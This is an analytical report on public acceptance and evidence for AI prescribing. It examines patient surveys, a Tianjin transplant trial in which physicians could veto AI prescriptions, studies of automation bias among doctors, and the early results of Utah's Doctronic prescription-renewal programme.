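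The 7.8% is the share of respondents whose favourite arrangement was AI going first. Respondents could name only one favourite, even if they found all three arrangements acceptable. Pew asked about acceptability instead, and 47% were open to AI making a diagnosis if a human did the final review. The two arrangements are nearly the same, so much of the gap between 7.8% and 47% probably comes from asking people for their first choice rather than for everything they would accept.

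Kirchberger's sample also differed sharply from the American public. It came from a commercial panel of volunteers. Of the respondents, 65% were men, only 4% were under 30, and half reported household incomes of at least $125,000. Some may not have read the questions carefully. When asked how their doctor had reacted when they discussed AI information about symptoms, 91% picked a specific reaction. In Verasight's survey, which asked about a different period, 56% of respondents had not used AI for their health in the previous three months, so it seems unlikely that nine in ten Americans have discussed such information with their doctor.

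*Current patient attitudes to artificial intelligence applications in radiology* (Maclean, Aniq and colleagues, 2026) reports an 18-item survey of 162 outpatients who came to a London hospital network for scans between September 2023 and January 2024. Most thought AI would be useful in healthcare (78%) and should have a place in it (64%). But when asked "Would you trust a computer to make medical decisions?", 50% leaned towards no and 23% towards yes.

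Fear of errors cannot fully explain that distrust. Only 29% thought AI would make more errors than doctors, so even if all of them distrusted the computer, another 21% of the sample distrusted it without expecting more errors. Other answers suggest that they might miss personal attention. Of those surveyed, 93% thought it important to be treated as a person and not a number, and 80% would not be satisfied with an AI decision that ignored their feelings.

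The same patients strongly favoured keeping doctors responsible when AI contributes to medical decisions (71% against 9%). Maclean and colleagues treat this as opposition to autonomous AI, but wanting a doctor to be responsible is different from wanting a doctor to review every decision. A patient could be happy for software to renew his tablets without a doctor's review and still want a named doctor to answer for mistakes, and he might accept the service only on that condition.

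Patients would probably accept software more readily for a routine renewal than for a complex diagnosis. With a renewal, they already have a diagnosis from a human and know the drug. If the software sends 40 mg of lisinopril instead of 10 mg, they can compare the new box with the old one, but they have little means of checking a diagnosis. A renewal also often involves no conversation, so patients lose less personal contact when software handles it. They would still miss some problems, because they cannot feel their potassium rising and may not know that a new medicine interacts with the old one.

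Patients may draw a similar line between checking for disease and treating it. Tamori, Yamashina and colleagues (2022), in *Acceptance of the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, cite a German survey about detecting melanoma, a skin cancer, in which 41% agreed with AI working alone and 94% with AI supporting a doctor. The 41% figure is several times the share of Americans comfortable with AI making medication decisions alone. The surveys differ in country, date and wording, but the comparison suggests that whether people accept AI without a doctor may depend on the task.

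### How the alternative affects the answer

People's answers to questions about AI depend partly on what they compare it with, and some surveys list an alternative. When Pew offered AI with human review as an option, only 13% of respondents chose to let AI take notes alone. In *How patients feel about using AI in healthcare*, a survey by Wolters Kluwer, which sells software and information to clinicians, patients were generally comfortable with AI taking notes autonomously. Many of the Pew respondents who wanted review might have accepted AI working alone if the poll hadn't mentioned review.

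The alternative to automated prescribing might be a familiar doctor, a long wait or no medicine at all. If the man with four tablets left can message a doctor who has known him for ten years and get an answer that afternoon, he gains little from software. If the next appointment is three weeks away, he would have no tablets for 17 days, and an unreviewed renewal may look safer than waiting. In their questions, neither Pew nor Verasight told respondents which of these situations to imagine.

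In a Sacred Heart University poll of 1,500 US adults in November 2025, 38% reported long waits for appointments and 24% found it hard to book one, according to TechTarget's *Consumers turn to AI to fill in healthcare experience gaps*. Kirchberger also cites research in which Americans split almost evenly between a human specialist and an "AI clinic", a far more favourable result for AI than his own.

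Researchers can measure such trade-offs with a discrete choice experiment. Respondents see pairs of services that differ in several features, such as the wait, the price and whether a clinician reads the case, and they pick one from each pair. In a simple version, each service gets a score:

score = *b* × (1 if a clinician reads the case first, otherwise 0) − *a* × (days of waiting)

A discrete choice experiment could estimate how many days people would wait for a human to review an AI-issued renewal. Researchers would infer from people's choices how much they value review and how much they dislike each day of waiting, then divide the first by the second. If the result were five days, a typical respondent would wait two days for a reviewed renewal rather than take an unreviewed one today, but would not wait ten. A realistic version would give more weight to each day of waiting after the tablets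 run out, since a man with four days of tablets left would spend the fifth day without medicine. No experiment of this kind on AI-issued renewals appears to exist yet, and it would measure acceptance better than another poll on how comfortable people feel.

Pew found that 86% of upper-income adults were open to AI ordering refills, with or without review, compared with 59% of lower-income adults. Richer Americans generally find it easier to see a doctor, which suggests that scarcity of doctors is not the main influence on people's answers. The figures do not rule out an effect of waiting times, because richer adults may also know AI better or feel more confident about correcting its mistakes. Still, it is risky to assume that patients with few alternatives will welcome the software.

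Older people take more long-term medicines, so they need more renewals. They are also more hopeful about medical AI than young people. In Pew's survey, 42% of adults aged 65 and over expected AI to improve patients' health and 26% expected it to make health worse, compared with 31% and 45% of adults under 30. The question was about health outcomes in general, so it does not show that older people would accept a renewal without human review.

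### Trust, willingness and use

Trust in AI in general, willingness to use a particular service, and actual use don't always go together. Tamori and colleagues documented the gap between trust and willingness in Japan in November 2018, well before chatbots became common. They defined medical AI as "the use of AI to determine diagnosis and treatment without requiring a doctor" and asked 399 doctors and 600 members of the public the same 20 questions. Across both groups, 65.4% thought AI would be essential in medicine in the future, but only 44.7% were willing to use it. About 73% were concerned about who would be accountable for an accident.

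Doctors were slightly more willing than the public to use AI, averaging 3.43 against 3.23 on a five-point scale. The difference is about a fifth of a standard deviation, which is small by convention. The two groups may also have understood "use" differently, since doctors could think of using AI on patients and the public of receiving care from it.

The questionnaire defined AI as needing no doctor, but it included questions about whether doctors could quickly master AI and whether AI would help them work more efficiently. Five months earlier, Japan's health ministry had announced that AI would only assist doctors, who would remain responsible for decisions. Some respondents probably had that arrangement in mind, so the 44.7% is a doubtful measure of support for care without a doctor, even in 2018.

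General trust in medical AI has not clearly risen since then. In December 2022, Pew found 39% of US adults comfortable with AI in their own care and 60% uncomfortable, according to The Hill's *Majority in new poll would be uncomfortable with health care provider*. In 2026 the shares were 30% and 60%, with 10% unsure. The 2022 shares add up to 99%, so comfort may have fallen because "unsure" was added as an answer option rather than because people changed their minds.

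Another poll, run by SSRS (2026) for Ohio State University's medical centre in January, found 42% open to AI as part of their care, down from 52% in 2024. In HealthDay's *Americans may be losing trust for AI in health care* (2026), Ravi Tripathi of the medical centre attributes the fall to the usual hype cycle of a new technology. Vaidya, by contrast, reports that Gallup's respondents are becoming more comfortable with AI making diagnosis and treatment decisions. The two polls' questions differed, and AI "as part of" care could mean anything from a scheduling tool to a prescriber.

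Many people use AI for their health, whatever they tell pollsters about trust. In a late 2025 survey of more than 5,500 people, West Health (2026) found that one in four US adults had used AI tools or chatbots for health information or advice. More than half of those users turned to AI before or after seeing a doctor. In Verasight's poll, 19.8% of adults had used AI in the previous three months to learn about medications or treatments. A prescribing service would require personal health information, and Pew found that 71% of people who use chatbots for health would be at least somewhat comfortable sharing it with one. But asking a chatbot about side effects is a much smaller commitment than taking a drug it prescribes, because the person asking can ignore the reply.

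Use does not always imply acceptance, because patients may not know that AI is involved. In Pew's survey, 16% of respondents said a provider had used AI in their care, and 46% were unsure. A clinic that switched prescription renewals to software without telling patients could report that nearly all of them used it, but it would not know whether any had agreed to it. In the Sacred Heart poll, 88% wanted providers to disclose their use of AI, and 83% thought patients should have the right to opt out.

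An experiment from 2019 comes closer to measuring what people accept in practice. Researchers at Boston University told one group of students that a doctor would assess them and another group that a computer would. According to Healthcare Dive, 40% of the first group went ahead, compared with 26% of the second, so uptake was about a third lower with the computer. Each group saw only one offer, so the experiment did not measure how many students would have chosen the computer if a doctor had also been available. The assessment also involved no prescription, and students in 2019 had far less experience of AI than patients have now.

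Patients' consent in the transplant trial and their use of Utah's renewal service are still more direct evidence of acceptance, though neither group is a cross-section of the public. Judging how widely patients accept any such service requires knowing how many were offered it as well as how many used it. For example, 500 users would be half of 1,000 patients who saw the option but only 2.5% of 20,000. Patients who must ask for a human reviewer may also stay with the software out of inertia, so a clinic that wants to know what they prefer would have to offer both options equally prominently and state the wait for each.

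## Trials in which an AI prescribes and a doctor can veto

In a trial that Chen and colleagues published in 2025, a model called daGOAT prescribed an immune-suppressing drug to patients at a transplant hospital in Tianjin, China, and physicians could overrule it. LaRocco and colleagues know of no other published trial of autonomous AI prescribing that enrolled patients and followed them, rather than testing software on old records. They also cite a 2023 systematic review of AI for medicines in primary care, in which Damiani and colleagues found no study at the higher levels of autonomy.

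### How daGOAT predicts severe disease

Transplants of blood-forming stem cells from a donor are a last resort for many blood diseases. The donated cells build a new immune system, which may attack the patient's tissues, a complication called graft-versus-host disease. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic forecasting of severe acute graft-versus-host disease after transplantation*, describe its severe acute form as a leading cause of death after these transplants, with transplant-related mortality of up to about 30% within 100 days.

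Extra immune suppression can help prevent the attack, but it also makes infection more likely. Liu and colleagues built and tested the model on the records of 584 adults, 16% of whom developed severe disease. A doctor who gave every such patient an additional drug would therefore expose about five in six to its risks for little benefit.

The model combines 15 facts about the patient, donor and transplant with up to 194 measurements that change over time, such as blood counts. Each day it calculates a score for the risk that severe disease will begin in the following 14 days:

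risk score today = contribution of the transplant facts + sum of the contributions of all measurements available from the last 14 days

How much a measurement contributes depends on its value and on the day it was taken, because the immune system is regrowing throughout this period. The same blood count can be reassuring in the second week and worrying in the fourth.

Liu and colleagues tested how well the score ranked patients. Their main measure was the probability that a patient who later developed severe disease had a higher score than one who did not, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This probability was highest on day 23 after the transplant, at 0.78 in repeated tests within the older records and 0.94 in 65 later patients.

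How much more risk high-scoring patients face is much less certain. In the older records, patients in the top sixth of scores on day 23 had about twice the risk of the other patients. In the later group, they had 18 times the risk (95% confidence interval about 4 to 86). During the first two weeks, simpler models that used only the transplant facts did better than daGOAT. There is also little time to act on a good prediction, since a quarter of the adults who developed severe disease had done so by day 24.

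### What the software prescribed

The trial enrolled 115 patients with incompletely matched donors, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of its registry record, *Prevention of Severe Acute Graft-versus-host Disease in Adult Patients*. Twice a day, patients with a high predicted risk were to take 5 mg of ruxolitinib, which suppresses the immune system, and those at moderate risk were to take 2.5 mg. Those at low risk were to receive only the usual preventive treatment. Patients on ruxolitinib were to continue until at least day 60 and stop after day 100.

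The research team had already chosen the drug, ruxolitinib, and two possible doses. The model decided which patients would get it and at which dose. Clinicians still had a judgement to make after the prescription, because the plan allowed them to halve the dose or pause the drug "as appropriate" if a patient's neutrophils, the white cells that fight bacteria, fell dangerously low.

In the hospital software that Zhang and colleagues propose for conditional autonomy, the physician clicks "Submit" to accept a completed order or "Void" to reject it, and nothing goes to the pharmacy before the physician decides. This is prior review, although the screen in the trial may have worked differently.

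Zhang and colleagues report that in Tianjin, where physicians had a veto, most physicians and patients agreed to let the AI prescribe, and compliance was high. The AI was making new prescriptions for a high-risk drug in medically complex patients, the kind of decision that respondents to the American survey were least willing to hand over. No more than 5% of them would let software make it without sign-off.

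Zhang and colleagues give no figures for "most" or "high", and neither they nor Shen and colleagues report how many participants developed severe disease. The exact compliance rate matters for judging the veto. If doctors followed 99% of the prescriptions, they hardly used it, but if they followed 85%, they overruled about one in seven, and the results would be much weaker evidence of how the software performs on its own.

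The patients' agreement is hard to interpret because each of them consented to the drug, the monitoring and the model together. A man who fears graft-versus-host disease may sign because he wants ruxolitinib, and care little whether a doctor or a model selects him for it. To measure acceptance of the model separately, researchers would have to offer the same drug and let patients choose whether a doctor or the model makes the selection.

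The physicians' agreement has a similar limitation, because the hospital's own institute developed the model. The physicians could question the colleagues who developed it and probably had more reason to trust it than doctors elsewhere would. Shen and colleagues call the trial a proof of concept and want further tests in other clinical settings.

### What the trial can show about the software

Every participant's treatment followed the model, so participants had to be compared with earlier patients. *A prospective, single-arm clinical trial of prevention of severe acute graft-versus-host disease*, the protocol from the Institute of Hematology & Blood Diseases Hospital, describes a plan to match each participant with three earlier patients by propensity score. This score estimates how likely a patient would have been to belong to the trial group, given their recorded characteristics. Matching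 on it makes the groups more alike, but it cannot correct for unrecorded characteristics or for general improvements in transplant care over the years.

The team planned for at least 102 participants. It assumed that 18% would develop severe disease without the new approach and hoped to reduce this to 8%. In a group of 102, that is a drop from about 18 cases to eight, so a modest change in the kind of patient admitted could account for a good part of it.

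Even a large, real fall in severe disease would not prove that the model had chosen the right patients, because ruxolitinib might have worked just as well if doctors had chosen them. *Efficacy and safety of ruxolitinib for graft-versus-host disease prophylaxis*, a meta-analysis of studies that used the drug preventively, found severe acute disease in only 2.9% of patients. Those studies were of fair quality, and their patients may have been at lower risk than the ones in Tianjin, but the figure suggests that the drug alone could explain a good result.

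A larger, randomised trial should improve on the historical comparison. Syfrah (2026), a website that republishes trial registrations, lists the trial as having 438 patients and a planned start in June 2026. In one group, daGOAT will assess patients between days 17 and 23, and those at moderate or high risk will take ruxolitinib. The control group will receive standard preventive treatment alone. The main outcome is severe disease within 100 days, and the researchers expect to finish collecting the data for it in December 2027.

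That trial can show whether the model and the drug together are better than standard care. It cannot show whether the model chooses patients better than a doctor would, because no group will receive ruxolitinib on a doctor's judgement. Adding a group in which everyone takes the drug would also help. If those patients did as well as the ones treated according to the model, the model's benefit would be sparing low-risk patients an unnecessary drug rather than preventing disease.

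The high compliance in the Tianjin trial is the main reason to apply its results to prescribing without a veto. If physicians accepted nearly every prescription, most patients would have received the same treatment without the veto. But the trial cannot show what would have happened to patients if they had taken the drugs that physicians rejected, and those few cases could matter more than all the others. For example, if physicians rejected five prescriptions because the patients had serious infections, removing the veto would have meant giving those five people a drug that weakens the immune system.

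A trial of this size could also miss uncommon but serious harms. When *n* patients have taken a treatment and none has suffered a particular harm, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*. Even if all 115 participants had received a prescription and none had been seriously harmed by it, that upper limit would be 2.6%, or about one in 38. Doctors might tolerate such a rate for a drug that prevents an often fatal complication, but not for routine blood-pressure tablets.

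A veto also does not protect against every kind of error, because physicians can reject only what the software proposes. If the model wrongly classes a patient as low-risk, it proposes no ruxolitinib, and the physician has to notice the omission herself, which is harder than judging a prescription on the screen.

### Trials of software that adjusts doses

In trials of insulin dosing, clinicians have been less involved, though the software has had less to decide. *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* (Nayak, Vakili and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial of 32 adults with type 2 diabetes who needed to start or adjust basal insulin, the long-acting kind that provides a background supply. Finding the right dose usually takes a series of small changes. The researchers randomly assigned participants to standard care or to a voice application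 that helped them make these changes at home.

Patients who used the application reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. They also took their insulin more reliably (83% against 50%), which may partly explain the faster result, because a dose is easier to adjust when the patient is taking it. The benefit could therefore have come from frequent contact as much as from good dosing decisions. With only 32 participants, the trial could reveal little about rare harms such as severe low blood sugar.

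In another trial, the patient rather than a doctor could overrule the software. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a 2026 review of randomised trials, describes how Unsworth and colleagues tested ABC4D, which learns from a patient's past meals and doses. Adults with type 1 diabetes used ABC4D for 12 weeks and an ordinary dose calculator for another 12, in random order. The 33 people in the analysis accepted 78.7% of ABC4D's mealtime recommendations and 93.5% of the ordinary calculator's. They also tended to cut the dose by more when they overruled ABC4D than when they overruled the ordinary calculator.

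ABC4D was safe but did not improve blood sugar. The review suggests that patients' reluctance to follow the advice may have reduced its effect. Patients may also have been right to take less insulin, and their caution may have kept the trial safe. Nobody can tell which, because the patients never took the doses they rejected. Any trial that counts vetoes without checking whether each was correct would have the same problem.

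With the Omnipod 6 algorithm described earlier, the pump delivers insulin every five minutes without approval from a patient or clinician. But these systems all dose insulin only after someone has established that the patient needs it. The Tianjin model had to determine whether a patient needed a drug at all, and a physician could still veto its decision.

*Artificial Intelligence Should Not Prescribe Alone*, a 2026 editorial, concludes that current evidence may justify supervised use of medical AI in selected tasks, but not autonomous prescribing. This is a fair reading of the trials, though it assumes that supervisors notice when the software is wrong.

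### Whether doctors catch wrong recommendations

Qazi and colleagues tested that assumption in Pakistan between June and August 2025 (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Each worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. The trial randomly assigned physicians to receive either error-free suggestions or suggestions containing deliberate, clinically significant errors. Under the protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, reviewers scored the answers without knowing which suggestions a physician had seen.

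According to AI-Rx, a medical newsletter, physicians who received flawed advice averaged 73.3% on diagnostic accuracy, while the others averaged 84.9%. The difference is 11.6 percentage points, but the newsletter gives it as 14, which may be an adjusted estimate. The advice contained errors in only three of the six cases, so if those errors caused the whole difference, accuracy in those three cases fell by about 23 points.

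Both groups could use ChatGPT, so the experiment compared bad advice with good advice, not with no advice. Part of the gap may reflect the good advice the first group missed rather than harm from the errors. However, bad advice can leave clinicians less accurate than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong advice pushed accuracy below its starting level.

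A prescribing queue might make the problem worse. A doctor with a veto sees the software's answer every time, already filled in, whereas about 70% of the participants in Pakistan chose to consult ChatGPT. She also sees a long run of correct prescriptions before a wrong one, while the participants had errors in half of their cases, which should have made them more suspicious.

The closest test of how a run of correct AI suggestions affects doctors comes from radiology. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers classified 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced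 readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

Those figures may not carry over to prescribing, but they can illustrate how many errors a veto might miss. Suppose software writes 10,000 prescriptions and 100 are wrong. A doctor who stopped wrong prescriptions as often as the very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions would miss about 55 of the 100. At the rate of the inexperienced ones, she would miss 80.

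The doctor will also reject some correct prescriptions. If she rejects just 1% of the 9,900 correct ones, 99 patients miss a medicine they should have had, which is more than the number of wrong prescriptions she stops. The more vigilant doctor prevents more errors than she adds only if she rejects fewer than about one in 218 correct prescriptions. A higher rate of mistaken vetoes may be acceptable if a wrong prescription usually does much more harm than a missed one. For the man with four lisinopril tablets left, a mistaken veto may mean only a phone call, if someone makes it before he runs out.

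There is little direct evidence on prescribing, but it supports the same conclusion. *Black Box Warning*, an article on AI in infectious disease medicine, cites a study in which erroneous alerts during electronic prescribing increased prescribing errors overall. It also cites research in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases, and one in ten patients received unnecessary drugs as a result.

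How well a veto works probably depends on what the doctor can check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to software more as its output becomes harder to verify, and that explanations do not reliably help. If a renewal lists 40 mg of lisinopril for a man who has always taken 10 mg, his doctor can see the discrepancy at once. A transplant physician can check a patient's blood counts before approving ruxolitinib, but she cannot mentally recalculate a risk score built from 194 measurements over two weeks. Her veto is therefore a reasonable safeguard against giving the drug to someone who cannot tolerate it, but a poor one against a faulty prediction.

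None of these experiments followed doctors through months of approving mostly correct prescriptions. A hospital could measure their vigilance by adding deliberately wrong prescriptions to the queue, counting how many the doctors reject, and making sure none reach the pharmacy. It would have to repeat the test, because a doctor who reads every order in her first week may be approving them without reading by her tenth.

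## Utah's prescription-renewal programme and its results

Utah's plan goes further than any of these trials. In its last phase, software would send renewals to pharmacies, and physicians would review only a sample of them afterwards. Public reports do not show that the programme has reached that phase. They describe a first phase in which a physician must approve every renewal before it goes out, so the results below are for renewals that the software drafted and a physician approved.

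The terms appear in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The parties signed the agreement on 23 and 24 October 2025, despite the word "Draft" in its title. Doctronic began renewing prescriptions in December, according to The Salt Lake Tribune (2026). The Utah Department of Commerce announced the programme on 6 January in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026).

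### From request to pharmacy

Suppose the man with four lisinopril tablets left lives in Utah. He first sees a notice that he is dealing with AI, with details of how Doctronic will use his data and how to complain to the state. He confirms that he is in Utah, uploads an identity document and a selfie, and pays $4, according to Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026). The fee is not in the agreement. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported that Doctronic has described the fee as temporary.

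Under the agreement, the patient also photographs his pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose from the picture, checks that the name matches his, and searches Surescripts, a network of pharmacy records, for his latest prescription. If a doctor has since raised his dose from 10 mg to 20 mg, the case goes to a physician licensed in Utah.

A chatbot then asks the patient how he takes the tablets, what they are for and whether they are working. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and any blood tests he should have had. The software compares his answers with clinical guidelines and decides whether a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days is appropriate. It is not allowed to change his dose or start a new drug. Once a physician approves, the order, labelled as AI-generated, goes to the pharmacy he has chosen.

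The software must escalate if his case is too complex, if the information conflicts, or if his condition suggests the medicine may be causing a problem. He can ask for a human at any stage, and the pharmacist can refer the renewal to a Doctronic physician. He must see a clinician in person or by video after a limited number of renewals, and the agreement allows that number to vary by medicine.

### The medicines and the missing medical record

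The original list had 192 medicines in nine groups, such as cardiovascular drugs, drugs for mental and brain health, and women's health. It included lisinopril; vitamin E and melatonin, which are sold without prescription in the United States; and apixaban, a blood thinner that can cause fatal bleeding. Many of the prescribers LaRocco and colleagues surveyed would probably not have called apixaban low-risk, and almost none supported renewing high-risk drugs without review.

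The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (6 May 2026) lists the programme's exclusions as controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Critics dispute whether the list of renewable drugs leaves out all those that need monitoring. Doctors and pharmacists licensed in Utah checked that list before launch and had several more drugs removed. The state has since removed flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and butalbital, a sedative found in some headache tablets, which leaves 190 drugs. The memorandum also proposed extra checks for blood thinners, steroids and one diuretic.

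The same memorandum discusses a weakness that no drug list can fully remove. Surescripts shows what pharmacies have dispensed, but it does not reliably show blood-pressure readings, test results, new diagnoses or hospital letters. If a hospital doctor told the man last month to stop taking lisinopril, the old prescription could still look active. He would have to report the change himself, and patients do not always remember or understand such instructions.

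State officials considered requiring Doctronic to obtain a full medical record, or arrange a free telehealth appointment, before it could renew any prescription. They recommended a weaker rule, under which the company offers both and records the patient's reason for declining. One argument for the weaker rule was access to care. By one estimate, 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and many of them may have no record that Doctronic could easily retrieve. Another argument was that ordinary practice often relies on no more information than Doctronic would have under this rule. Utah pharmacists, for example, may already dispense an emergency refill from the pharmacy's own file without the prescriber's authorisation.

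The pharmacy comparison only partly supports the weaker rule. An emergency refill covers the patient until someone can reach the prescriber, whereas Doctronic can renew the same medicine for 90 days at a time, more than once. The officials acknowledged that a pharmacist may know the patient and that missing records matter most in long-term treatment.

### What the number 250 counts

The agreement sets out three phases. In phase one, a physician reviews every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In phase two, which covers the next 1,000 patients, the software sends renewals itself and physicians review all of them afterwards. In phase three, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month, so no clinician would read the other 90–95% unless something went wrong or the software escalated them.

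Accounts differ on how long phase one lasts. The signed agreement applies it to the first 250 patients, and *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* describes it the same way. Becker's Hospital Review, citing a January Politico report, reported 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine.

According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the programme could originally advance after 250 prescriptions in total. Now each medication group advances separately after 250 prescriptions within that group, and the state must still approve the move. The count is of prescriptions, so a patient who renews three medicines counts three times.

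The new rule is considerably safer because physicians must check 250 renewals in each drug group, not just 250 overall. Under the old rule, 250 renewals, mostly for statins and blood-pressure tablets, could have ended prior review for every blood thinner on the list, even if physicians had checked only a handful of blood-thinner renewals. If the state is using the nine groups in the original list, physicians must now check at least 2,250 renewals before the whole programme can leave phase one. But some groups are very broad. The cardiovascular group has about 40 drugs, and a few common ones could still account for most of its 250 renewals.

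The state also requires good results, so reaching 250 should not be enough by itself. The agreement lists measures for phase one, including the share of requests that the software approves and how often physicians agree with it, but does not state what figures would be acceptable. A later Utah programme, by contrast, requires at least 95% agreement before prior review can end.

No public report shows any group leaving phase one. In July, ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. In October, Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report, still described a doctor approving every renewal. The number of completed renewals is consistent with this. Fewer than 600 had been completed by the end of September, so at most two groups could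 have reached 250.

The 12-month term ended in October 2026. State officials had said beforehand that continuing the programme would require a decision. The agreement allows one extension of up to 12 months, although the state's general rules allow two. Without an extension, the legal relief ends and Doctronic has 30 days to submit a final report on harms, complaints and legal action. Articles from November describe the programme as still operating but do not mention a formal extension.

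### The study behind the approval

Doctronic supported its application with a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth consultations. Both of the company's founders are among the study's authors. The researchers compared the software's conclusions with those of the clinicians who had treated the patients. The leading diagnosis matched in 81% of cases and the treatment plan in 99.2%. Experts reviewed the cases in which the diagnoses differed and judged the software's performance better in 36.1% of them.

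The software and the clinician gave different diagnoses in 95 cases but different treatments in only four, so in at least 91 cases they disagreed about the most likely illness and still agreed on what to do. This can happen in urgent care, where several viral infections call for the same rest and fluids. It also suggests that agreement on treatment was easy to reach, so the 99.2% rate is weak evidence that the software would notice when a patient needs something different.

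The study also tested a different task from the one that Utah approved. Urgent-care patients describe a new complaint, while a patient who wants a renewal may feel well. Software that recognises every sinus infection could still miss that a man's kidneys have deteriorated since his doctor first prescribed lisinopril. The 500 cases did not test whether the software could match a pill bottle to a pharmacy record, notice an overdue check-up or recognise that a patient no longer needed a drug.

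Oskowitz, one of the founders, told Politico that the software was "infinitely safer than a human doctor", according to Becker's Hospital Review. The study cannot support that claim, because it measured agreement with doctors rather than harm to patients.

### The first five months

In May the state published results for renewals themselves. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The first physician to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them and wanted more information about the rest. A second physician reviewed the disputed cases. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two judged the renewal appropriate.

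The software escalated the other 28% of cases. Physicians thought 69% of these escalations were right and 31% were overly cautious. The table applies these percentages to 1,000 requests.

| Software's decision | Physicians' judgement | Requests per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First physician agreed | 655 |
| Renew | First physician wanted more information, second approved | 43 |
| Renew | Neither physician approved | 22 |
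| Escalate | Escalation was appropriate | 193 |
| Escalate | Escalation was overly cautious | 87 |

The 22 renewals that neither physician approved matter most for the later phases, when the software would send them anyway. Not all of them would cause harm, since physicians often wanted something like a confirmatory laboratory result, which might have been normal. The 87 unnecessary escalations take up doctors' time and delay patients who may be running out of tablets.

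The 97% figure is somewhat inflated because the second physician reviewed only the cases in which the first had objected, so the second review could raise the approval rate but never lower it. Physicians often disagree about the same patient, and a second physician might well have objected to some of the 655 renewals that the first approved. The 91% figure better indicates how often a single physician would agree.

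Neither percentage measures how well the software separates safe requests from doubtful ones. If physicians would have renewed the 87 cases they called overcautious, the first reviewers favoured renewal in 742 of the 1,000 cases. A program that approved everything would therefore have matched them 74% of the time. Doctronic's software matched them in 848 cases, or 85%, which is a much smaller improvement than the 97% figure suggests.

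The review process may also have raised agreement between the physicians and the software. The physicians worked for Doctronic, and they were checking decisions the software had already made, which invites automation bias. They also judged each renewal on the information the software had gathered. If the chatbot failed to ask about a recent hospital stay, both the software and the physician could approve the renewal without knowing about it. In a stricter test, independent physicians would question a sample of the patients themselves and decide before seeing the software's answer.

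Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small but does not give the number of cases, so it is impossible to calculate a margin of error. Oskowitz told the publication that Doctronic could "tune the system" to approve more requests after seeing the overcautious decisions. Doing so would reduce the 87 unnecessary escalations but would probably increase the 22, unless the software also became better at telling cases apart. The state's data sheet, however, called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

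### January to September

The Utah Investigative Journalism Project later obtained figures that Doctronic had reported to the state for January to September. Nonalgorithmic's newsletter article *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) summarises them. Doctronic received 2,317 requests, and the software completed fewer than 600, about a quarter. Reviewers flagged 13 renewals for safety concerns, and both physicians disagreed with the software on these.

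The completion rate of about a quarter is probably lower than the earlier 72% because the two figures have different denominators. The 72% covers cases in which the software reached a decision, while the 2,317 may include people who gave up at the identity check, asked for a drug that was not on the list, or never paid. If "completed" means that the software recommended renewal, and it was still doing so in 72% of decisions, only about 830 requests reached a decision. No published breakdown accounts for the other 1,500 or so.

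The rate of safety concerns is uncertain for the same reason. It is more than 2% if the reviewers looked only at completed renewals (13 of fewer than 600), and about 0.6% if they looked at all 2,317 requests. The higher rate is more likely because the 13 were among "reviewed renewals", and it is close to the 3% of recommended renewals that neither physician approved in the first five months. However, a safety concern is more specific than a wish for more information, so the two rates may not measure the same thing.

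Nonalgorithmic does not identify the physicians who flagged the 13 cases. The company has publicly cited 97% agreement and no adverse events, and the state has begun checking the company's data with ten volunteer clinicians. Independent reviewers are better than company employees, but their conclusions will depend on how the state chooses the cases and whether the volunteers can see any information that the software did not have.

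The request figures are also some of the first evidence of what patients do when they can use such a service. About 257 requests a month is modest for a whole state, especially since some patients make several. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that repeat use was "off the charts", which suggests that some patients were satisfied. But nobody has published how many people saw the offer and turned it down. A doctor also approved each renewal, so patients' use of the service does not show that they would accept one without that check.

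### What an absence of reported harm can prove

After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had rated the cases in which its software and physicians disagreed, and it rated none above "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside security testers found weaknesses that someone might exploit by deliberately manipulating the software. The state responded that safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely and blocked prescriptions for controlled drugs.

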